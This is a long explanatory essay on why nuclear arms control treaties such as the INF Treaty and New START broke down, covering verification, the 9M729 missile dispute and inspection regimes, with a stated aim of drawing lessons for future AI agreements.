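# Why nuclear arms control treaties collapsed, and what that implies for agreements on AI

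## What did the nuclear treaties limit, and which of them have ended?

In nuclear arms control, states that might fight each other agree to restrict their nuclear weapons, or the missiles and aircraft that carry them. The United States and the Soviet Union opened their first talks on long-range missiles in 1969. Over the next four decades, Washington and Moscow concluded a series of treaties that capped, cut or banned particular weapons, and larger groups of states reached agreements on conventional forces in Europe, nuclear tests and the spread of nuclear weapons to new countries. The world's stock of nuclear warheads fell from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000 today, according to *The End of New START*, a fact sheet from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington research group. Both the treaties and the end of the Cold War contributed to that fall.

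Most of these agreements have now ended or stopped working. New START, the last treaty that limited the long-range nuclear forces of the United States and Russia, expired on 5 February 2026 and has no successor. The presidents of the United States, Russia and China met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and promised "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks". There are still no negotiations, according to *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), an editorial from the Arms Control Association, which campaigns for such treaties. People who want an international agreement on artificial intelligence often take nuclear arms control as their model, so how it collapsed is relevant to them too.

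### Why rivals agree to limits

Perkovich's *No Losers* uses the classic definition of arms control as military cooperation between potential enemies to make war less likely, make it less destructive if it happens, and lower the cost of preparing for it.

The fear of surprise attack explains much of the first aim. Suppose two states keep their missiles in fixed silos, and each missile carries ten accurate warheads. If an attacker needs two warheads to be sure of destroying a silo, one missile can destroy five. Each side therefore has an incentive to fire first, and in a crisis each knows that the other has it too. *The Purposes of Arms Control*, a study of why states sign such agreements, calls the approach that tries to remove this incentive "stability". In its account, supporters of this approach would restrict weapons that give an advantage to whoever strikes first and leave alone those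 that can survive a first strike, such as missiles on submarines. They also distrust missile defences, because a defence too weak to stop a full attack might still stop the few missiles that an enemy has left after being hit.

In January 1967, President Lyndon Johnson wrote secretly to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin. Johnson explained that he was under pressure to build missile defences and more weapons that could get through Soviet defences. He expected that if he gave way, Kosygin would feel bound to do the same, and both countries would spend enormous sums without becoming much safer. Perkovich treats this letter as the start of the process that led to the first treaties.

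Limits also make military planning easier. A government that cannot count its rival's missiles has to prepare for a high estimate, and the rival responds to those preparations by raising its own. A limit that both sides can check narrows the range of estimates. The Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2025), a catalogue of agreements prepared for the US Congress, lists easier military planning and protection against surprise among the benefits that supporters see. It also records critics' view that such agreements restrain the United States too much while doing little to restrain its adversaries.

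Governments also negotiate to gain an advantage over rivals. In the naval treaties between the world wars, the United States and Britain held Japan to six units of naval strength for every ten of their own. Governments can have different reasons for signing the same treaty, and *The Purposes of Arms Control* points out that successful agreements have usually served several motives at once. It also notes that scholars disagree about whether weapons can be classed as stabilising or destabilising.

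### Kinds of agreement, and the terms they use

A limit allows weapons up to a set ceiling. A ban prohibits a whole class of weapon and is simpler to check, because a single forbidden missile proves a breach, while checking a limit requires counting. Test restrictions make new designs harder to develop, since a state that cannot set off a nuclear explosion is less sure that a new warhead will work, but they leave existing arsenals alone. Transparency measures need not restrict any weapon. The Open Skies Treaty, for example, allowed its members to fly unarmed aircraft over each other's territory and take photographs. Non-proliferation agreements govern who may have nuclear weapons, and mostly don't limit how many the existing owners may keep.

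A warhead is the explosive device, and a delivery vehicle carries it to the target. A launcher fires a missile and can be a silo, a submarine tube or a vehicle on land. Because one missile can carry several warheads, a cap on launchers does not determine how many warheads a country can fire.

Deployed warheads are, roughly, the ones ready for use. The Arms Control Association's *U.S.-Soviet/Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2002) gives the American definition of "operationally deployed" from that period, which covered warheads mated to their delivery vehicles and ready for launch, but not warheads in storage. New START counted each heavy bomber as one warhead, however many it could carry, so the treaty's ceiling of 1,550 did not cover every warhead either country owned.

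Strategic weapons are nuclear weapons on intercontinental missiles, submarine-launched missiles and heavy bombers. Non-strategic weapons, also called tactical or theatre weapons, have shorter ranges. No treaty has capped the number of non-strategic warheads. The US Defense Department estimates that Russia has roughly 1,900 of them, compared with an estimated 200 for the United States, according to the Arms Control Association's summary of the bilateral agreements.

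Verification means judging from evidence whether a party is keeping an agreement. Some of the evidence comes from national technical means, a state's own tools for monitoring the other side without access to its territory, such as satellites and seismic stations. Satellites can count silos and submarines well, but they cannot show how many warheads sit under a missile's nose cone. Counting those requires on-site inspection, in which one party's inspectors visit the other's declared facilities under agreed rules.

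A signed treaty does not normally bind anyone until it enters into force, which usually requires each party to ratify it. In the United States, ratification takes the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. A party can later withdraw by giving notice, or suspend the treaty, which means it stops carrying out its obligations but remains a party. A treaty can also expire when its agreed term ends. Some agreements are political commitments, which are promises between governments that are not legally binding and can lapse without any procedure.

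### From SALT to New START

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) produced two agreements in May 1972. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited each side to 200 interceptors for defence against strategic missiles, later reduced to 100. The Interim Agreement froze launchers for five years. It allowed the United States 1,054 silos for intercontinental missiles and up to 710 submarine tubes, and the Soviet Union 1,618 silos and up to 950 tubes, provided that each side scrapped older launchers as it added new tubes. The Interim Agreement did not limit bombers or warhead numbers, so both countries could put more warheads on each missile.

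SALT II, signed in 1979, would have set a common ceiling of 2,250 missile launchers and heavy bombers. The Soviet Union would have had to give up about 270, while the United States was already below the ceiling and could have built more. President Jimmy Carter asked the Senate to set the treaty aside after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan that December. Both governments still pledged to respect its terms as a political commitment, and did so until President Ronald Reagan announced in May 1986 that the United States would no longer base its decisions on the treaty.

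The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and by June 1991 the two sides had destroyed 2,692 of them. Its inspections were more intrusive than any the two governments had accepted before, and they prepared the way for the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I), signed in July 1991. START I cut each side to 1,600 delivery vehicles and 6,000 warheads, as counted under the treaty's own rules. It did not enter into force until December 1994, because the Soviet Union had dissolved and Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus first had to agree to return the nuclear weapons on their soil to Russia.

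One of the largest reductions of the period happened without a treaty. In September 1991, President George H. W. Bush promised to withdraw nearly all American non-strategic nuclear weapons from deployment, and Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev made similar pledges eight days later. The Arms Control Association estimates that the United States withdrew about 5,000 warheads and the Soviet Union about 13,000. Neither side could inspect the other's reductions, and doubts persist about whether Russia carried out all its pledges.

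Later treaties depended on earlier ones. START II, signed in 1993, would have cut deployed strategic warheads to between 3,000 and 3,500 and banned land-based missiles with multiple warheads. Russia's parliament approved it on condition that the US Senate also ratify amendments to the ABM Treaty. The Senate did not, and the US withdrawal from the ABM Treaty in 2002 ended START II. The Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty, signed that year, limited deployed warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 but had no verification rules. It relied on those of START I, which expired in December 2009, and for the next fourteen months no treaty provided for inspections of strategic forces.

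New START took effect in February 2011. It allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers, and 800 launchers and heavy bombers, whether deployed or not. It also required inspections and regular exchanges of data. Both countries met the limits by the deadline of February 2018. Three years later they used the one extension the treaty permitted, which ran to February 2026.

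No treaty in force capped American or Soviet strategic missiles and bombers between October 1977, when the Interim Agreement expired, and December 1994, when START I took effect. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* is therefore not strictly correct in describing the period after New START's expiry as the first time since 1972 with no treaty cap on strategic nuclear weapons. During the earlier gap, though, the two governments had the ABM Treaty and, for the first half, mutual promises to observe the SALT limits, while in 2026 they have neither. Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, reported that Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, told parliament his country would stay within the New START limits only as long as the United States did. Washington had not replied to Russia's offer of a mutual pledge when the treaty expired.

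### Nine agreements and what became of them

The table includes agreements outside the US-Russian sequence because several of them broke down in the same years. The last column shows who first took a formal step away from each agreement, which is not necessarily who was to blame. Cases where the parties accuse each other of an earlier breach are noted in the entry.

| Agreement | What it limited | How parties checked it | How it ended or weakened | Who acted first |
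|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), 1968 | Spread of nuclear weapons beyond five recognised states; all parties also promise to pursue disarmament | Inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in states without nuclear weapons | Still in force; three review conferences in a row (2015, 2022, 2026) closed without an agreed outcome | North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003 |
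| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Defences against strategic missiles | National technical means | US withdrawal, June 2002 | United States |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | All ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500–5,500 km | On-site inspections until 2001; national technical means | US withdrawal, August 2019 | United States, after accusing Russia of building a banned missile, the 9M729; Russia denied it and made counter-charges |
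| Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) Treaty, 1990 | Tanks, armoured vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters between the Atlantic and the Urals | Data exchanges and on-site inspections | Russian suspension in 2007 and withdrawal in November 2023; NATO members then suspended it | Russia |
| Open Skies Treaty, 1992 | No weapons; it gave members a right to observation flights | The flights themselves, with images open to all members | US withdrawal in November 2020, Russian withdrawal in December 2021 | United States, after accusing Russia of restricting flights |
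| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, 1996 | All nuclear explosions | A worldwide network of monitoring stations; on-site inspections only after entry into force | Never entered into force; Russia revoked its ratification in November 2023 | The US Senate voted against ratification in 1999; Russia was first to revoke one |
| Plutonium disposition agreement, 2000 | At least 34 tonnes of weapons-grade plutonium on each side, for permanent disposal | Planned IAEA monitoring, which never began | Russian suspension in October 2016, formal termination in October 2025 | Russia, which objected to a US change of disposal method |
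| New START, 2010 | Deployed strategic warheads, missiles, bombers and launchers | On-site inspections, data exchanges, national technical means | Inspections stopped in 2020; Russian suspension in February 2023; expiry on 5 February 2026 | Russia, by suspending; both sides had agreed to the 2020 halt |
| Iran nuclear deal, 2015 | Iran's uranium enrichment, stockpile and centrifuges | IAEA inspections and continuous monitoring | US withdrawal in 2018; return of UN sanctions in September 2025 | United States |

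The Iran deal was a political commitment that the UN Security Council endorsed in a resolution. Iran agreed for fifteen years to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent, far below weapons grade, and to hold no more than 300 kilograms of it. In return, the other parties lifted sanctions. The Arms Control Association's *The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA) at a Glance* describes an unusual procedure for restoring them, called snapback. If a party complained of serious non-compliance, the Security Council had to vote on whether to keep the sanctions lifted. A single veto would bring them back, so no member could block their return on its own.

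Britain, France and Germany used that mechanism in 2025, seven years after the American withdrawal and a few months after Israel and the United States had bombed Iranian nuclear sites. They say the old UN sanctions have applied again since 28 September 2025. Davenport (2025) reported in *Iran Nuclear Talks Stalled After Sanctions Reimposed* that China, Iran and Russia call the move legally flawed and hold that the whole resolution lapsed on its planned end date of 18 October. Either way, the limits in the 2015 deal no longer apply. Iran was keeping IAEA inspectors out of the bombed sites, so outsiders could not tell how much of the programme had survived.

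The NPT is the only agreement in the table that is both in force and nearly universal. A failed review conference does not change any member's obligations, so the three consecutive failures are a sign of discord more than a legal weakening. The main obstacle at the 2026 conference was a sentence declaring that Iran could never seek or acquire nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). The United States insisted on the sentence, but Iran rejected it and wanted the text to condemn the attacks on its facilities. Iran's withdrawal from the treaty would be more serious than another failed conference. A senior member of Iran's parliament said on 23 November 2026 that several bills to leave the treaty were ready and awaited a decision from the country's leadership, according to RIA Novosti's *Иран подготовил несколько законопроектов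 о выходе из ДНЯО, заявил депутат* (2026).

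## How did a dispute over one missile end the INF Treaty?

Of the nine agreements in the table, the INF Treaty ended most directly because of an accusation of cheating. The United States first publicly accused Russia of violating the treaty in 2014 and withdrew five years later. Throughout that time, the two governments disagreed about how far one Russian missile could fly.

### What the treaty banned, and how long inspectors could check

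In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a missile with three warheads and a range of about 4,000 kilometres. It could reach most of NATO's European members but not the United States, and some European leaders doubted that an American president would risk New York to defend Bonn. In December 1979 NATO decided to station 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles and 464 cruise missiles in five European countries, and to offer Moscow negotiations at the same time. In November 1981 Reagan proposed that both sides give up all such missiles. Perkovich traces that offer partly to Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defense, and partly to domestic politics, since an administration asking Congress for new weapons does better if it appears to pursue arms control. Few people expected the Soviet Union to accept the proposal, but under Gorbachev it did.

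The 1987 INF Treaty banned ground-launched ballistic and cruise missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, whether they carried nuclear or conventional warheads. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*.

The treaty left missiles on ships and aircraft legal, which became a Russian grievance. Chekov (2024), a Russian scholar, describes the cuts as limited and as falling more heavily on the Soviet Union. He quotes the American analyst Michael Kofman, who thought the treaty favoured a maritime power like the United States and held back a land power like Russia. The unequal cuts are weak evidence of unfairness, since the Soviet Union had more of the banned missiles to give up. Kofman's point about geography is stronger, although by 2015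 Russia also had ship-launched cruise missiles, which it fired more than 1,500 kilometres from the Caspian Sea into Syria.

The treaty text, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduces, gave each side 20 inspections a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five. Inspectors could visit only sites on an agreed list. Each side could also keep a continuous watch at the gates of one factory, the Americans at Votkinsk in Russia and the Soviets at Magna in Utah. These rights expired in 2001, thirteen years after the treaty took effect, but the ban had no end date, so each government then had to rely on its own national technical means. Koch, Scheber and Guthe (2018) observe in *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* that ten years of checks after the last missiles were gone had seemed ample in 1987.

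### How two permitted tests could reveal a banned missile

A cruise missile flies on wings under engine power, so it can turn, circle or come down early. The treaty therefore defined its range as the greatest distance it could cover before running out of fuel. A missile able to fly 2,000 kilometres broke the ban even if it never flew more than 400 in tests.

Another rule made an exception for missiles meant to be launched from ships or aircraft. Either side could test these at any range from a fixed launcher on land, as long as the launcher was used only for tests and looked different from an operational one.

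The fullest public account of the American evidence is a November 2018 statement, *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia’s INF Treaty Violation*. Coats said that Russia had begun secret work on the 9M729 missile, probably by the mid-2000s. Its designer, the Novator bureau, first tested it from a fixed launcher to distances well over 500 kilometres, then from a mobile launcher to distances below 500 kilometres, and finished the programme by 2015.

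Each kind of test could be legal by itself. The long flights were legal if the missile was intended for use at sea or on an aircraft, and the short flights if the missile could not fly 500 kilometres. But if the same missile made both, neither exception applies, because the long flights show that its range is over the limit and the short ones show that it works from a mobile launcher on land. The Diplomat's *Revealed US Intelligence Chief Clarifies the Nature of Russia’s INF Treaty Violation* (2018) explains that, after the long tests, the missile would break the treaty as soon as Russia put it on a road-mobile launcher.

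The argument depends on the missile being the same one. Novator was developing similar, legal cruise missiles at the time and testing them at the same site, and Coats thought Russia had counted on them for cover. The similarity also means that the United States could conceivably have misidentified the missile, and it has not published the sensor data that would rule out such an error.

American intelligence took years to make the connection. Rose Gottemoeller, then the State Department's under secretary for arms control, told Congress in 2015 that the United States had known of the tests since 2008 but had learned only later in the series that the missile was ground-launched. The Obama administration briefed members of Congress in late 2011, raised the matter with Russia in May 2013 and told its NATO allies in January 2014. Two Republican senators, Roger Wicker and Kelly Ayotte, asked whether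 the administration had kept quiet to protect New START, which the Senate was debating in 2010. The public record does not rule that out, but Gottemoeller's explanation fits the evidence Coats described, because a long flight from a test stand would have revealed no violation.

The United States publicly accused Russia of violating the treaty in July 2014, in the State Department's annual report on treaty compliance. The report did not name the missile or give any evidence, and outside experts spent the next three years guessing which missile was involved. Russia began to deploy it in December 2016, according to press reports that General Paul Selva, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, confirmed to Congress the following March. The Trump administration identified the missile as the 9M729 in November 2017.

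### Russia's denial

Until then Russia had not acknowledged that the missile existed. Afterwards it said the 9M729 existed but did not violate the treaty. In November 2018 Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov described it as an improved missile for the Iskander-M, a short-range system. He said it had flown less than 480 kilometres in a test at maximum range in September 2017.

On 23 January 2019 the Russian military showed the missile's launch canister to foreign attachés and journalists. Officers said the missile had a range of 480 kilometres and was slightly longer than the 9M728, an older missile that was not in dispute, because its warhead and guidance system were larger. American and NATO officials stayed away and called the event a publicity exercise.

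Neither the display nor Ryabkov's figure rebuts the American charge. A closed canister shows a missile's approximate size but not how much fuel it holds. If the American account is correct, a flight of under 480 kilometres from a mobile launcher is to be expected. Russia needed to explain the long flights from the fixed launcher, but Coats said it refused to answer questions about them, even though Washington had supplied details such as the test coordinates and the names of the companies that made the missile.

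Governments with reasons to doubt the charge against Russia came to accept it. In October 2018 NATO's secretary general, Jens Stoltenberg, still called a violation only the most plausible assessment. In December the alliance's foreign ministers declared that the 9M729 broke the treaty. Germany wanted to save the treaty, but its foreign minister, Heiko Maas, said in January 2019 that Russia had a missile that violated it. Perkovich, who strongly criticizes American withdrawals from other agreements, writes that Russia cheated on this one.

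More evidence has come from the war in Ukraine. Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, said in October 2025 that Russia had been firing the 9M729 at his country, and a Ukrainian military source told Reuters that one had flown more than 1,200 kilometres. Ukraine is a party to the war, and a missile built in 2025 may differ from those of 2018. But if the reported distance is right, it is hard to believe that the 9M729 could never fly beyond 480 kilometres.

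### Russia's charges against the United States

Russia made three accusations of its own. The oldest, about target missiles, is weak. The United States fires rockets as targets to test its missile defences. One of these, the Hera, used stages from retired Minuteman II missiles and flew about 1,000 kilometres. Russia said that such rockets were intermediate-range missiles. But the treaty expressly allowed each side to launch boosters made from existing stages for research, from fixed launchers at declared sites, and the targets had never carried warheads.

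Russia also argued that armed drones met the treaty's definition of a cruise missile: an unmanned, self-propelled vehicle that flies by aerodynamic lift and delivers a weapon. Read literally, the definition does cover them. American officials replied that a drone flies home and can be used again. The Congressional Research Service adds that a remote pilot controls it, but this is a poor answer because an aircraft with its pilot on the ground is still unmanned. A better one is that the treaty measures range from the point of launch to the point of impact, which assumes a one-way flight. The negotiators of 1987 had not provided for armed drones, and the two governments could have settled the matter by agreeing on a clearer definition.

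The charge about the Mk 41 launcher is stronger. American warships use this set of vertical tubes to fire both defensive interceptors and Tomahawk cruise missiles, which have ranges far above 500 kilometres. In May 2016 a land-based missile-defence site with Mk 41 tubes became operational in Romania, and Russia said the tubes could launch Tomahawks from there. The treaty's somewhat circular definitions made a launcher illegal if it was for launching ground-launched cruise missiles, and the Tomahawk of that time was a naval weapon. American officials also said the Romanian launchers lacked the software and fire-control equipment to fire one.

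Russia could not check that from outside. Other arms control agreements have required visible differences between similar systems with different purposes, but the INF Treaty did not require any here. On 18 August 2019, sixteen days after the treaty ended, the United States fired a Tomahawk from a Mk 41 launcher on land. President Vladimir Putin said the test put the violation beyond dispute, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia, China Criticize U.S. Missile Test*. The test showed that a land-based Mk 41 can fire a Tomahawk once it has the right equipment, but not that the launchers in Romania had that equipment. Russia's military worry was therefore reasonable, but it had not proven a breach.

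### Why no procedure could settle the dispute

The treaty had set up a Special Verification Commission, where either side could call a meeting to discuss compliance. It had not met since 2000, but at American request it met in November 2016 and again in December 2017. Each side apparently repeated its position. The commission was only a meeting of the parties, with no power to order an inspection or rule on who was right.

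Extending the original inspections would probably not have caught the 9M729 either. They covered former missile bases and support sites on the agreed list, but no factories except Votkinsk, a ballistic missile plant where inspectors monitored only the gates. Novator could have developed a new cruise missile without an inspector coming near it. Continued visits might have made concealment riskier and kept up a habit of answering questions, but inspectors would not have measured the range of a missile at an unlisted site.

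New inspection rights could have done more. Inspectors with access to a missile's fuel tank and engine could have estimated its range. They could also have compared it with the 9M728 and counted launchers at their bases. But they could not have reconstructed a flight from years earlier without the test data. A demonstration launch would have shown little about the missile's maximum range, because Russia could have loaded less fuel or brought the missile down early.

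In Geneva on 15 January 2019, Russia offered to exhibit the 9M729 and demonstrate that it could not reach the forbidden range, if the United States showed that the Mk 41 launchers in Romania could not be converted to fire cruise missiles. Andrea Thompson, Gottemoeller's successor, rejected the offer because, as she correctly argued, looking at the missile would not confirm how far it could travel. The United States would accept only the verified destruction of the missile, its launchers and its supporting equipment. But nobody tested whether Russia would have agreed to a more thorough examination, and American technicians could have helped to determine whether the Mk 41 launchers could be converted.

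The Congressional Research Service describes another way to handle the dispute. The United States would have listed the suspect tests, Russia would have produced its flight data, and experts from both sides would have reviewed the records together. This would have required a Russian government willing to admit there was something to discuss and an American government willing to reveal how much it knew.

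The transparency–security trade-off usually troubles the side under inspection, because access that proves compliance can also expose military secrets. In this dispute it also troubled the accuser, the United States. The Arms Control Association's *Russia Must Immediately Resolve INF Treaty Noncompliance Issue* argued that American secrecy made it easier for Russia to deny the violation and harder for allies to press Moscow. Coats answered that Russia kept asking for more information to find out how the United States had detected the missile. Both claims can be true, but the delay in naming the missile still seems to have hurt the American case, given how quickly Russia changed its story once the name was public.

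### What the United States did after detecting the missile

The American strategist Fred Iklé is known for asking, in a 1961 article, what happens after one side detects a violation. He had already argued in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960) that the risk of detection deters a government only if it expects the consequences to outweigh what it gains by cheating. Roberts's *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (2001) sets out the possible consequences that Iklé considered.

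Iklé expected little from world opinion, because memories are short. He thought sanctions were hard to sustain, because the injured country often has other business with the violator that it considers more important. Some military responses only restore the balance that would have existed without the agreement. These deter poorly, because a country that cheats gains if it escapes detection and is no worse off than before if it is caught. Iklé preferred measures that leave the violator worse off than if it had never signed, though the injured country then has to spend more on defence and risk an arms race.

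The United States began at the mild end of this range. For three years it mainly complained in private, published annual findings and briefed allies. In December 2015 Gottemoeller told Congress that exposure had restrained Russia, which had not yet deployed the missile. Russia deployed it a year later. In December 2017 the Trump administration announced economic measures against entities involved in making the missile, and research on an American ground-launched missile of the same class. It promised to stop both if Russia complied with the treaty.

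That promise gave Russia some reason to comply, but other statements had weakened the incentive. Brian McKeon, a senior Pentagon official, had told Congress in 2015 that the United States was making military investments that would go ahead whether or not Russia returned to compliance, so those investments gave Russia no reason to comply.

Withdrawal was a restorative measure in Iklé's sense because it let the United States build what Russia had already built. President Donald Trump announced the withdrawal on 20 October 2018. In December Secretary of State Mike Pompeo gave Russia 60 days to comply, and on 2 February 2019 the United States suspended the treaty and gave the required six months' notice. Russia suspended it the same day. Stephen Rademaker, a former State Department official, had warned Congress that Russia might welcome an American exit and that the response to a breach should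 not reward the violator.

American officials have disagreed about how much harm the missile did. In early 2017 James Mattis, the incoming defense secretary, told the Senate that the violation would not give Russia a significant military advantage. DiNanno (2026), the State Department's under secretary for arms control, quoted Iklé and said in *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation* that Russian violations of the INF and Open Skies treaties had created an "intolerable disadvantage". Neither official was neutral. Mattis was speaking while the administration still hoped to save the treaty, and DiNanno was defending the withdrawal in a speech. Still, Mattis's assessment suggests why Washington was slow to impose serious penalties.

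An earlier dispute, over a Soviet radar, ended in compliance. In 1983 the United States detected the large radar near Krasnoyarsk, deep inside the country, where the ABM Treaty did not allow one. Moscow said it was for tracking objects in space, but stopped construction in 1987, admitted the breach in 1989 and began to dismantle the radar in 1990. Koch and colleagues compared this episode with German rearmament after 1919, Iraq's weapons programmes and North Korea's nuclear programme, and found that only the radar dispute had ended in peaceful compliance. They concluded that the outcome depended mostly on whether the violator or the enforcer cared more about it. In the radar case, Washington held out for over six years, and a reforming leader came to power in Moscow. The study covers only known violations, so it can't show how often states comply.

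The dispute over the 9M729 was harder to resolve than the one over the Soviet radar. The radar was visible by satellite and looked just like other Soviet early-warning radars, whereas the missile resembled legal ones and could move by road. Russia also wanted the missile more than the Soviet Union, in the end, wanted the radar. And Moscow had no change of leadership in 2019 that could offer a way out.

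### Did China drive the American exit?

When Trump announced the withdrawal, he cited Russia's violation and also China, which was not a party to the treaty and was building the kind of missiles it banned. Some observers regard China as the real reason and the 9M729 as the pretext. Supporters of withdrawal wanted land-based missiles in Asia. They argued that launchers in Japan, the Philippines or northern Australia would help because Chinese forces could attack American air bases in the region and the navy had too many other tasks. Opponents answered that the United States could cover the same targets from ships and aircraft, which the treaty allowed.

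The timing somewhat supports the China explanation. Russia had deployed the missile by the end of 2016, but the Trump administration was still promising to preserve the treaty in December 2017. Ten months later it reversed course, and no newly reported Russian step explains the change. In the meantime, John Bolton had become national security adviser. Before taking office, he had argued that the Russian breach was an opportunity to leave a treaty that did not bind China, North Korea or Iran.

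China's missiles cannot be the whole explanation, however. They had been a concern for years, and neither the Bush nor the Obama administration withdrew because of them. Russia's violation also gave the United States a reason for leaving that its allies would support, and in February 2019 NATO declared Russia solely responsible for the treaty's end. An exit justified by China alone would have been much harder to defend in Europe. Most likely, China made withdrawal attractive, but the United States needed the violation to carry it out. Whether Trump would have stayed in if Russia had destroyed the missile is unknown, because Russia never accepted the American offer.

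Russia had a similar problem with its neighbours. Robert Gates, then US defense secretary, writes in his memoir that his Russian counterpart, Sergei Ivanov, told him in 2007 that Moscow wanted to leave the treaty to counter Iran, Pakistan and China. That year the two governments jointly called at the United Nations for every country with such missiles to join the ban, but none did. Russia could have withdrawn legally with six months' notice. Coats believed that it chose to build the missile in secret so that the United States would remain bound.

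### Missiles of this range return

In September 2019 Putin said Russia would produce intermediate-range missiles but promised not to deploy them unless the United States did so first. NATO governments maintained that Russia had already deployed several battalions of the 9M729, so they saw this as an offer to preserve a Russian advantage. Russia said that the 9M729 had a range of less than 500 kilometres and that the promise therefore did not apply to it.

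The first new American launcher to go abroad was Typhon, a truck-mounted system that fires Tomahawks, which the US Army sent to the Philippines for exercises in April 2024. That July the US and German governments announced that American units with long-range missiles would begin deploying to Germany in 2026.

Russia fired a new intermediate-range ballistic missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro in November 2024. The Pentagon said its design came from the RS-26, a missile that had already exposed a gap in the INF Treaty. Under the treaty, a ballistic missile's range was the longest distance it had flown in a test, so one flight beyond 5,500 kilometres made it an intercontinental missile, which the treaty didn't ban. Senators had worried about this gap in 1988. The RS-26 flew about 5,800 kilometres in May 2012, and its next two tests covered only about 2,050 kilometres.

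On 4 August 2025 Russia's foreign ministry announced that Russia no longer considered itself bound by its moratorium, citing American deployments in Europe and Asia. At the end of that year the Russian defence ministry said Oreshnik missiles had entered service in Belarus, which borders three NATO members.

Deployment on the Western side has been slower. DiNanno said in February 2026 that American systems of this range were near deployment. Höller reported in May that neither of Germany's plans for obtaining Typhon, through an American unit or its own purchase, was working out (*German defense minister laments long-range strike 'gap' caused by planned US drawdown*, 2026). In July, the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, said the United States had agreed to sell Germany Tomahawks and let it station them on German soil, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Marschflugkörper "Tomahawk" soll "Fähigkeitslücke"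 schließen* (2026). In September, Großwald's *Pistorius and Hegseth Sign a Statement of Intent on US Arms Production* (2026) reported that internal documents put the arrival of the first Tomahawk in 2031, two years later than planned.

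## How did New START lose its inspections and then its limits?

The INF Treaty broke down because the United States believed Russia had built a forbidden weapon, but it never accused Russia of building up far beyond New START's limits. Inspections under New START stopped in 2020, and Russia ended most other checks in 2023. For the treaty's last three years, both governments promised to keep to its limits but did not let each other verify that they had.

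### What the treaty counted

New START limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 deployed and non-deployed launchers and bombers. It counted the warheads actually on each missile. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty*, START I had usually counted every missile of a given type as carrying the most warheads ever tested on that type. The newer rule let each country choose how many warheads to put on each missile, but the other country could no longer work out the warhead total by counting launchers.

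Each bomber counted as one warhead, even an American bomber that could carry up to 20 nuclear cruise missiles. Bombers aren't normally kept loaded, so inspectors would have had little to count. This rule is one reason independent estimates of deployed warheads can exceed the treaty's limit of 1,550 without either country having breached it. *Inspections without Inspectors* (Morić and Korda, 2025) gives estimates of 1,770 for the United States and 1,718 for Russia.

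### One inspection at Minot

On 23 August 2011, ten Russian inspectors visited Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota, which operates Minuteman III intercontinental missiles. The base had 24 hours' notice, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New START Comes to Minot*.

Russia already knew a good deal about the base. Twice a year, the two governments exchanged databases showing, among other things, how many warheads were on the missiles at each base. Every missile had a unique identifier, usually its factory serial number, and the owner had to notify the other side when the missile moved or changed status. Russia had to give 48 hours' notice before a new missile left the Votkinsk factory, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*.

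In this kind of inspection, the hosts first gave the inspectors a list of how many warheads were on each deployed missile at the base. The inspectors then chose one missile and looked at its front end. The hosts could cover the warheads to protect design secrets, as long as the inspectors could still count them.

A false declaration could therefore be detected in several ways. If the hosts gave inspectors a true list, its total might not match the database, and if they gave a false one, the inspectors might pick a missile that contradicted it. A missile with an unlisted identifier, or one in the wrong place, was itself a violation. A satellite might also photograph a missile being moved without notification.

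Random inspections were much better at exposing a large deception than a small one, which would also have mattered less militarily. The treaty allowed 18 inspections a year, up to ten of them at bases with deployed weapons. If one missile in five secretly carried an extra warhead, ten random checks would have about an 89 percent chance of finding at least one of them (1 − 0.8¹⁰). If only one missile in fifty did, the chance would be about 18 percent. Edward Warner, who represented the US defense secretary in the negotiations, told senators that each side would know the other could uncover discrepancies, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Inspection Regime is the Key to New Start*.

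By February 2023 the two countries had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged 25,449 notifications, according to *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023), a legal chronology in the American Journal of International Law. The Bilateral Consultative Commission, where the parties discussed problems with the treaty, had met 19 times.

### From a pandemic pause to a refusal

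In March 2020 the United States and Russia agreed to halt New START inspections because of COVID-19. That year the Trump administration tried and failed to replace the treaty with a broader agreement that included China. In February 2021, weeks after Joe Biden took office, the two countries extended the treaty for five years. The extension kept the limits in force, but inspections remained suspended.

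The Biden administration decided in June 2022 not to renew the pause, and on 8 August it told Russia it intended to carry out an inspection. By then Russia had invaded Ukraine, and the United States and its allies had imposed sanctions. Within a day Russia exempted all its facilities from inspection, citing a treaty clause on temporary exemptions. It said Western restrictions prevented Russian inspectors from flying to the United States, while American inspectors faced no similar obstacle in Russia.

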